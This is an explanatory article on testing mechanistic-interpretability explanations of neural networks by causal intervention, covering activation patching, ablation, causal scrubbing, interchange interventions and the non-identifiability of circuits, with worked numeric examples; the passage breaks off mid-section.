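# Testing explanations of neural networks by causal intervention, and how far the results can be trusted

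## What it means to test an explanation by intervening on a network

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on data. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a network's builders can measure how well it performs a task without knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks work. Its researchers propose, for example, that a certain part of a network detects repeated names. To test this, they change the network's internal state partway through a computation and observe the effect on the output. Such a change is called an intervention, and researchers often treat its result as ground truth.

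### What a language model computes

Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. A model first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, and copies information mainly from the tokens with large weights. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The MLP's individual units are called neurons.

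Heads and MLPs add to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. The vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

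A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces while processing a particular input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

### What counts as an explanation

Much of the literature uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and has to supply the missing name, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. They measured its performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the average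 difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons: the answer is a single token, the names, places and objects vary in a controlled way, and results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

An explanation of the behaviour can take several forms. It can assign a role to one kind of component, such as the "name mover" heads that Wang and colleagues describe, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. It can specify a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the task; theirs has 26 heads in seven groups. It can state an algorithm, in this case to find all the names, remove any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Or it can be a sentence such as "this neuron stands for the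 colour blue".

These explanations specify different things. A list of heads doesn't specify what the heads compute, and an algorithm that isn't tied to particular parts of the network could describe a completely different network that solves the same task. But all of them are causal claims. If the name mover heads supply the answer, then changing their output should change the answer in a direction that the explanation predicts.

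### Information that is present but not used

An older way to study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains information about the property. Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is a separate model, so its success doesn't show whether the original network uses that information.

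*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network, small enough to check by hand, in which a hidden unit holds information that the output doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. Of its three hidden units, the first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit's value. A probe can read the partial sum from the first unit without error. From that result alone, someone could easily conclude that the network adds two numbers and then adds the third. When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Overwriting the first unit with 100 leaves the output at 6.

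Large trained networks show the same thing less clearly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to detect whether a statement is true. The researchers had instructed the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network finds and that are active on few inputs. Some features mattered both to the probe and to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing those flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When the researchers picked the features on half of the data and tested on the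 other half, the gap between the first two kinds of set shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The features that matter most to the probe therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to what drives them.

Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations at these positions flips the answer, although a probe recovers little about the count. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

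### One patching experiment, step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The two inputs differ in the detail under study. For the IOI task, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) replaces the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name. The clean input "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" becomes the corrupted input "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

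Suppose we are testing the four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads. In their account, these heads carry the signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The experiment takes three runs. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Input | What the experimenter does | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "… John gave a drink to" | Saves the activations | 3.0 |
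| Corrupted | "… Mary gave a drink to" | Nothing | −2.5 |
| Patched | "… Mary gave a drink to" | Overwrites the four heads' outputs with the saved ones | 1.7 |

In the patched run the network processes the corrupted sentence normally until it reaches the chosen heads. Their outputs come from the clean run instead, and everything later in the network computes as usual from the mixture. To compare results across sentences, researchers divide the recovered difference by the largest difference there was to recover:

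score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.7 + 2.5) / (3.0 + 2.5) = 4.2 / 5.5 = 0.76

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Here the four heads restore about three quarters of it. A score can also go above 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value, or below 0 if it pushes the result below the corrupted value. Barez and colleagues note that the score becomes hard to interpret when the clean and corrupted values are close together.

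Logit difference is a popular measure partly because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only detect that some name should come next. It is also roughly additive, since each component adds its output to the residual stream. In this example, however, the difference rises when the logit for "John" falls as well as when the logit for "Mary" rises, so a patch that merely damages the network and flattens its predictions would look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the individual logits.

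Patching can only identify components that represent something that differs between the two inputs. Both sentences above are in English and call for a name, so components that represent those facts have nearly the same values in both runs, and swapping them has almost no effect. The results therefore depend on the corruption. If the experimenter exchanges the two names throughout ("Mary and John … Mary"), the right answer becomes "John" but is still the second name in the sentence. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, patching then finds components that represent which name is the answer and misses those that represent its position. The corruption used in the table changes both the name and its position.

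Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every component and look for the ones with large effects. This gives an initial but incomplete picture of which components matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, scoring by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had found the circuit with path patching, a more precise method that replaces a component's activation only along its connection to selected later components. The rest of the network still receives the original value, so researchers can test whether one head affects another directly or only through a third.

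### Removing a component

An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. Ablations can be done in more than one way, because a component always outputs something and the experimenter has to decide what to replace that output with.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, and suggested that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of set therefore matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name and an average over those would have preserved that clue. They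 averaged only within the same sentence template, so that grammatical information would survive.

Resample ablation replaces the activation with the one from a different input, which is the same operation as patching from a corrupted run into a clean one. Noise ablation replaces the activation with random numbers or adds them to it. In a well-known variant, the experimenter adds noise to the input vectors of the key tokens to produce a corrupted run, then restores clean activations one component at a time. The four methods can give different results for the same component.

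### Restoring a signal and destroying it

Patching works in two directions. The example above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

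Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component, as a small example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose component C produces the output and depends on components A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A in a clean run (noising) breaks the output, but restoring A in a corrupted run (denoising) does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring A in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A in a clean run does nothing, because B is still intact. A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. The second case is a real concern because trained networks do contain backup components.

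"Sufficient" can also mislead, because a component can pass the test without being able to produce the answer on its own. Suppose a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's saved activation restores the answer, because that activation already includes the result of the head's copying. The test shows that all the relevant information passes through the neuron.

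Researchers test a whole circuit more strictly, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation, intervening only on attention heads and leaving the MLPs intact. Their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The claim that the circuit is sufficient therefore holds with the MLPs running as usual, and the test doesn't show that its 26 heads can perform the task by themselves.

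### Why interventions came to count as ground truth

Probing was the dominant method in the late 2010s. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write that researchers turned away from it because it lacked consistent baselines and causal checks. They date the wider spread of causal methods to 2020, when a method appeared for scoring neurons and attention heads by their causal effect. The underlying idea, which comes from the philosophy and statistics of causation, is to find out what a part contributes by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that part had been different.

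In most sciences, researchers cannot observe the second half of that comparison, because a patient, for example, either takes the drug or does not. With a neural network, they can run the same input again with the same weights and change only one activation. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that brain researchers can record only some neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, while researchers studying an artificial network can record every neuron for as many inputs as they like. They can also set any neuron to any value and rewind, which is impossible in a living brain. Geiger and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems" in which the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes having "ground-truth knowledge" of the causal relations between components, and the evaluation protocol of Barez and colleagues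 includes a step for measuring "ground-truth intervention effects".

Patching every connection in a large model separately takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the connections together. The estimates can be wrong, but researchers can check any of them by performing the actual intervention.

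Testing an explanation by intervening on a network can involve two different claims. The first is that replacing a particular component's value with a particular other value, on a given input, changed the output by a certain amount on a chosen measure. Apart from programming mistakes, this is true by construction for any single run, and only an average over many inputs carries sampling error. The second claim is that the effect reveals the natural mechanism, which is the computation the network performs on ordinary inputs when nobody intervenes. This is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the measurement is exact.

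Suppose, for example, that a neuron has the value 5 on every input, and later layers depend on that 5 as a fixed offset. Setting the neuron to zero ruins the model's performance on IOI sentences, so by this test the neuron is necessary for the task. But its value is the same whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", so it cannot determine which name the model chooses. Mean ablation has no effect, because it replaces the neuron's value with its average, which is also 5. Both measurements are exact, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the first that the neuron identifies the indirect object.

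A better choice of ablation fixes the inference here, but other failures are harder to notice. The patched network may enter a state that no ordinary input produces, or another component may take over the work of the missing one. Even when a patch has a large effect and the activation looks ordinary, the mechanism can remain unclear. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* observes that patching the counting models shows which positions influence the answer, but not whether they hold the count or some intermediate signal. Similarly, the score of 0.76 in the worked example measures how much of the answer the four heads can restore on that pair of sentences, but several explanations of what the heads compute would predict the same score.

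## Tests of a whole explanation: causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Patching a component shows whether that component affects the output. An explanation of a whole behaviour is a stronger claim, that each part has a particular role and the rest of the network can be ignored. A small invented network illustrates the difference. It reads a number from 0 to 9 and always correctly answers "even" or "odd". Component A outputs 1 on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and 0 on all others. Component C outputs 1 on the number 0 only. The network answers "even" when the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

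Suppose a researcher proposes that A detects whether the number is even and that nothing else matters. Setting A to zero makes the network wrong on 2, 4, 6 and 8, so accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The drop shows that A matters, as the researcher expected, but the explanation is wrong because A doesn't respond to 0.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the explanation determines which interventions to make. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph whose nodes are simple quantities, such as whether a number is even, and matches each node to a part of the network. Any part without a match is unimportant under the hypothesis.

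An explanation of what each component represents implies which activations should be interchangeable. If a component represents only whether the number is even, its activation on 8 should work as well when the input is 4. If a component is unimportant, its activation on any input should work. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

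In the invented network, A's activation on 4 may be replaced with its activation on any of the five even numbers, and C's with its activation on any of the ten numbers. For an even input, A's replacement is 1 four times out of five. In the remaining fifth of cases, the answer is right only if C's replacement comes from the number 0, which has a one in ten chance. For an odd input, A's replacement is always 0, and the answer is wrong only when C's comes from the number 0.

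accuracy on even numbers = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

accuracy on odd numbers = 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

The average is 0.86. If guessing scores 0.50, the hypothesis recovers (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 72% of the performance. Changing the hypothesis to "A detects even numbers other than 0, and C detects 0" raises the figure to 100%.

Real networks have many layers, so the swaps are nested. The procedure works backwards from the output and picks new inputs at every step, as if each path through the network had its own input. One of Redwood Research's hypotheses mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Calling a component "unimportant" means only that its output carries no relevant information about the current input. The network may still need that output to take typical values, so the researchers use resample ablation.

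### What the recovered percentage means

The researchers tried the method on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. After "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", such a head attends to the token that followed the earlier "urs" and predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head in the second layer then attends to a position where the copied token matches the current one.

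The induction head compares its query with its keys to find matching positions, then passes on the values from those positions. On this account, the query should depend only on the current token, the keys only on the head that copies previous tokens, and the values only on the tokens at the matching positions.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests these claims on a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated text raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of that 0.053 difference it recovered. Scrubbing only the values recovered 90%, only the keys 79%, only the queries 51%, and all three together 35%.

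The standard account therefore describes a real pathway but omits much of the information that determines where these heads attend. The researchers improved it in steps, letting the induction heads compare the last three tokens instead of one and allowing for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. One revised hypothesis recovered 91%. A more specific one, in which those first-layer heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, recovered 86%.

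It is hard to know how good 86% is. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage can exceed 100 or be negative, and that it has little meaning as a fraction. The loss that counts as 0% also varies between experiments. It was the loss with the heads' outputs swapped out in the induction heads experiment, but the much worse loss after shuffling the correct labels for a small network that checks whether parentheses balance.

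The parentheses network had a loss of 0.0003, which rose to 4.30 when the labels were shuffled. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, so the hypothesis recovered 72% of the difference. But this loss was higher than that of a model with a constant output. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have had a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network did better than a constant answer on accuracy. It classified 82% of sequences correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would have been right 74% of the time.

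In a comment a few months after publication, one of Redwood Research's authors regretted assuming that they knew how to interpret these numbers. The author proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. A later comment by an author cites the low scores as part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research. However, a reply reports that a published account of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing.

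The original post also lists ways a wrong hypothesis can pass. If every even number in the data were also above 100, a component that detects large numbers would pass as a detector of even ones. Omitting a component can also help a hypothesis pass. Some networks contain components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, those components only hurt performance, so scrambling them improves it and can hide errors elsewhere in the hypothesis. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, choosing those that change the score most.

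### Running the algorithm alongside the network

Causal scrubbing uses the proposed explanation only to decide which swaps to make. In a second line of work, researchers also run the explanation as a program, intervene on the program and the network in the same way, and compare the results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. It treats the network and the program as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value.

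To compare the two models, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that says which part of the network's activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention that the map can translate:

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after (translation of the intervention)

In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions. In an interchange intervention, they choose a base input and a source input. They run the algorithm on the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. They do the same in the network by patching the activations aligned with that variable. Then they check whether the two outputs agree.

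One algorithm for adding three numbers computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. A natural map for the small adding network described earlier aligns S with the hidden unit that holds this partial sum but doesn't affect the output. The table compares that network with an invented variant that has the same hidden units but computes its output by adding the partial sum to the third number. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6.

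| Run | Algorithm | Original network | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input, no intervention | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Source input, no intervention | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Base input, with S taken from the source | 9 + 3 = 12 | 6 | 12 |

The two networks give the same output on every ordinary input, and only the interchange tells them apart.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

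IIA = (interchanges with matching outputs) / (all interchanges tested)

When a task has few possible answers, some matches occur by chance. In the even-or-odd network, a patch that did nothing would match the prediction for half of all pairs, because half of all source numbers have the same parity as the base. Patching A, the supposed detector of even numbers, gives an IIA of 86%. All the mismatches involve the number 0. For example, if the base is 0 and the source is 3, the algorithm predicts "odd", but C still responds to the 0, so the network answers "even".

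### Learning the alignment map

In early work of this kind, researchers had to guess which parts of a network to align with which variables. A wrong guess can hide a causal structure that the network does have, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out. Guessing is especially difficult when no single neuron represents the variable, which may instead correspond to a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many neurons).

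Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions from data. It relies on a patch that swaps only part of an activation:

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the activations on the base and source inputs, written as columns of numbers. The rows of the matrix R are directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Multiplying an activation by R gives how far it extends along each direction, and multiplying the result by Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) converts it back into neuron values. The new activation matches the source along these directions and the base along every direction at right angles to them.

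In the even-or-odd network, the activations of A and C are (0, 1) for the base number 0 and (0, 0) for the source number 3. Suppose R has a single row that weights A and C equally, (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (0, −1), and the part of this along the chosen direction is (−0.5, −0.5). Adding that part to the base pair gives the patched pair (−0.5, 0.5), which sums to 0, and the network outputs "odd" as predicted. Over all pairs of numbers, the IIA rises from 86% to 100%.

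To find such a direction, a researcher chooses the algorithm, the place in the network to patch and the number of directions. For each pair of base and source inputs in a training set, the algorithm supplies the output the patched network should give. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the patched network's output closer to that target, while the network's weights stay fixed. Afterwards, the researcher measures IIA on input pairs that weren't used in training.

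This makes a trained test different from a fixed one. The patch on A tested a claim the researcher had made in advance, and the claim failed. Learning the direction replaced it with the claim that the sum of A and C represents whether the number is even. In a larger network, the search covers far more candidates. A single direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 adjustable numbers, and training sets them to the values that make the network behave most like the algorithm.

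A high score therefore shows that some set of directions can control the output in the way the algorithm predicts. Testing on new pairs rules out the possibility that training only memorised the old ones. But a high score doesn't show that the network uses those directions on ordinary inputs, since DAS can find pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate. With a flexible enough map, even unrelated algorithms can pass. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher looked in the wrong layer or allowed too few directions, or that gradient descent missed a good solution.

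### Checking a graph drawn from a substitute model

Both procedures need a hypothesis to test. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated hypotheses with a substitute model, in which a transcoder replaced the original language model's MLPs. A transcoder is a separately trained network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For an 18-layer research model, the substitute with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

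To study a single prompt, the researchers make the substitute match the original exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as fixed error terms, and freezing the attention patterns at the original model's values. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how strongly each contributes to later features and to the output.

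They check the graph by perturbing features in the original model. When the 18-layer model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed into features that promote an acronym beginning with "DA". Suppressing the features for either word in the original model weakened those later features.

An addition problem gave a more mixed result. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and its graph has separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This fits the graph, because the size is about right and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

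Part of the agreement in such experiments is automatic because, with attention frozen, one feature affects the next through the same fixed weights that the graph's connections come from. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, so the effect on C is the informative result. The researchers also had some freedom in how they perturbed the model. A transcoder feature contributes to several layers, and in the case studies they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. They usually reversed a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and one group in the acronym example needed five times that strength to have a visible effect.

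One broader measurement depends less on hand-picked cases. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the change in later features. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of these effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. The comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

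They also made the same perturbations in the corrected substitute and the original model, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 means identical). The disagreement grew substantially over further layers. The evidence for the graphs is therefore stronger for a feature's effects a few layers later than for its effects much later in the network.

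### What counts as failure

A hypothesis fails causal scrubbing when the swaps it permits lower the network's average performance, so a researcher can avoid failure by claiming less. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100% of performance. This is why the induction researchers kept working after they reached 91%, and why they valued a more specific hypothesis that recovered 86%. Averaging can also hide errors that cancel across inputs. The appendix's reason for using averages is that matching the full distribution of outputs would also require explaining the network's random noise.

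An interchange intervention fails when the network's output differs from the algorithm's on a particular pair of inputs, so errors on different pairs can't cancel. But IIA compares only final outputs, so it can be high even when the algorithm contains steps that the network doesn't perform. In the extreme case where both always answer "yes", IIA is 100% whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps are. Swapping one variable at a time can also miss errors that appear only when several change together.

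An attribution graph fails a test when a perturbation's actual effects differ from the ones the graph predicts. These tests keep attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they can't expose a mistake about why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active just after the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that would make the model decline to answer. Explaining why the model answers a question about a familiar person therefore requires knowing what kept the features for declining inactive.

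## Why different explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation may pass the same causal test. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. The tests described so far often leave many alternatives possible, both for algorithms and for circuits.

### Aligning any algorithm with a network

Distributed alignment search patches directions in activation space, so its alignment map is a linear map that rotates the activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. A general map translates each activation into a code (a new list of numbers of the same length) and can translate the code back. For an interchange, the researcher translates the base and source activations into codes, copies the part that stands for the variable from the source code into the base code, and translates the result back into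 an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The theorem covers interchanges whose patched values come from actual inputs, and it needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could number, as texts and digital images do.
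- Distinct inputs keep distinct activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has at least one neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption can fail because a layer can discard information, but Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in models with large vocabularies, although the researchers cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

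A small invented network illustrates the proof. It takes two bits, a and b, and outputs whether they differ. One of its layers has two neurons, but only the first affects the output, which is "yes" if that neuron is positive.

| Input (a, b) | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | no | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | yes | (3, 3) |
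| 1, 1 | −1 | 4 | no | (4, 4) |

The first neuron in this layer already holds the finished answer, and nothing later compares two bits. It is therefore false that the layer holds a variable V, equal to a, which the network later compares with b. But the map in the last column makes this claim pass the test. The map represents each input by two copies of a number from 1 to 4, with a different number for each input. The first copy stands for V and the second for everything else, and either copy is enough to identify the input.

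With 0, 0 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, copying the first half of the code from the source gives (3, 1). No ordinary input has this code, so the researcher can choose which unused activation it translates back into. The algorithm compares V = 1 from the source with b = 0 from the base and predicts "yes". The researcher therefore assigns (3, 1) to the activation (1, 5), which makes the network output "yes". The researcher can do the same for the other eleven mixed codes, using a new value for the second neuron each time to keep the map reversible. IIA is then 100%.

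A rival algorithm might store b first and later compare it with a. For the same interchange it predicts "no", because the two values it compares are both 0. The rival also passes if the researcher assigns (3, 1) to an activation whose first neuron is negative and adjusts the other assignments in the same way. The list of assignments then already contains the result of the comparison, and the network only outputs it. The general proof uses the same method for infinitely many inputs and any number of layers.

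A linear map can't do this here. When the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, the algorithm predicts "no", because V = 1 and b = 1. Both inputs set the first neuron to 1, and their second neurons differ by only 1. Patching along any single direction changes the first neuron by at most 0.5, and patching the whole activation leaves it at 1, so the network outputs "yes" in both cases.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

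The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, and learning one from examples could still be impossible. Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks and, for comparison, linear maps.

In the first task, hierarchical equality, a small network reads four vectors and answers "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One candidate algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With linear maps, the algorithm's IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps could easily take the drop as evidence about where the network stores the two results.

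The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As training continued, simpler maps reached high scores too.

In practice, a flexible map doesn't make every algorithm pass. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and leaves all the comparing until later, had an IIA near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but when it was trained on 1.28 million, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training examples. The researchers concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

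The second task was IOI, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and outputs the other person's name. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size, even though those models can't do the task. The two smallest models can't do it even after full training.

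A model can match an algorithm for a task it can't do when the learned map has learned the task instead. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the patch changes nothing, and an untrained model gives its usual useless answer. It gives the right answers only when the patch mixes two different sentences, because then the map determines which activation the later layers receive.

The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

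These tests used new sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguishes a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. It may not distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one, since the researchers tried only one algorithm on this task.

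### What a linear map assumes

Most researchers already allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply under this restriction, but the restriction assumes that networks store each variable along a set of directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stored a variable by whether an activation lies inside or outside some sphere, no direction would encode it, and a linear test could reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, including one of recurrent networks (which read a sequence step by step).

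The choice of map can also determine which of two algorithms looks better. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say whether two vectors match. An equivalent formula is "q and (p or r)". With linear maps, the second formula scored higher, especially in later layers, where the first formula's score fell towards 50%. With non-linear maps, both scored almost 100% throughout. The linear result favours the second formula only if the network encodes its variables linearly, and the interchange test can't establish that because it assumes the encoding.

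Sutter and colleagues find the linear results on IOI intuitively more believable because they follow the model's accuracy, but say they can't justify this formally. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

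IIA therefore measures an algorithm and a map together. A high score is much better evidence when the map is simple and also works on new names than when the map is flexible and was tested only on familiar names.

### Several circuits in one small network

The same problem arises with circuits, even without a learned map. Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found several different circuits, interpretations and alignments that could satisfy the usual criteria at once.

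An invented example is small enough to search by hand. Another network for comparing two bits has three hidden units and answers "yes" when their sum is above 0.5:

- Unit 1 is 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, and otherwise 0.
- Unit 2 is 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, and otherwise 0.
- Unit 3 is 1 whenever the bits differ, and otherwise 0.

There are seven ways to keep at least one unit and set the rest to zero. Five of them preserve every answer. Two of the five are minimal, meaning that removing any further unit causes errors. One keeps only unit 3 and the other keeps only units 1 and 2, so they have no unit in common.

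The network uses two minimal circuits at once, and each passes a strict test of sufficiency. A researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other, but neither alone describes the whole network. Ablating either circuit in the full network changes no answers, because the other still works.

### Rival circuits in a language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between components and used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep as a circuit. The search rewarded circuits that answered correctly, had few connections and were needed for the rest of the model to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

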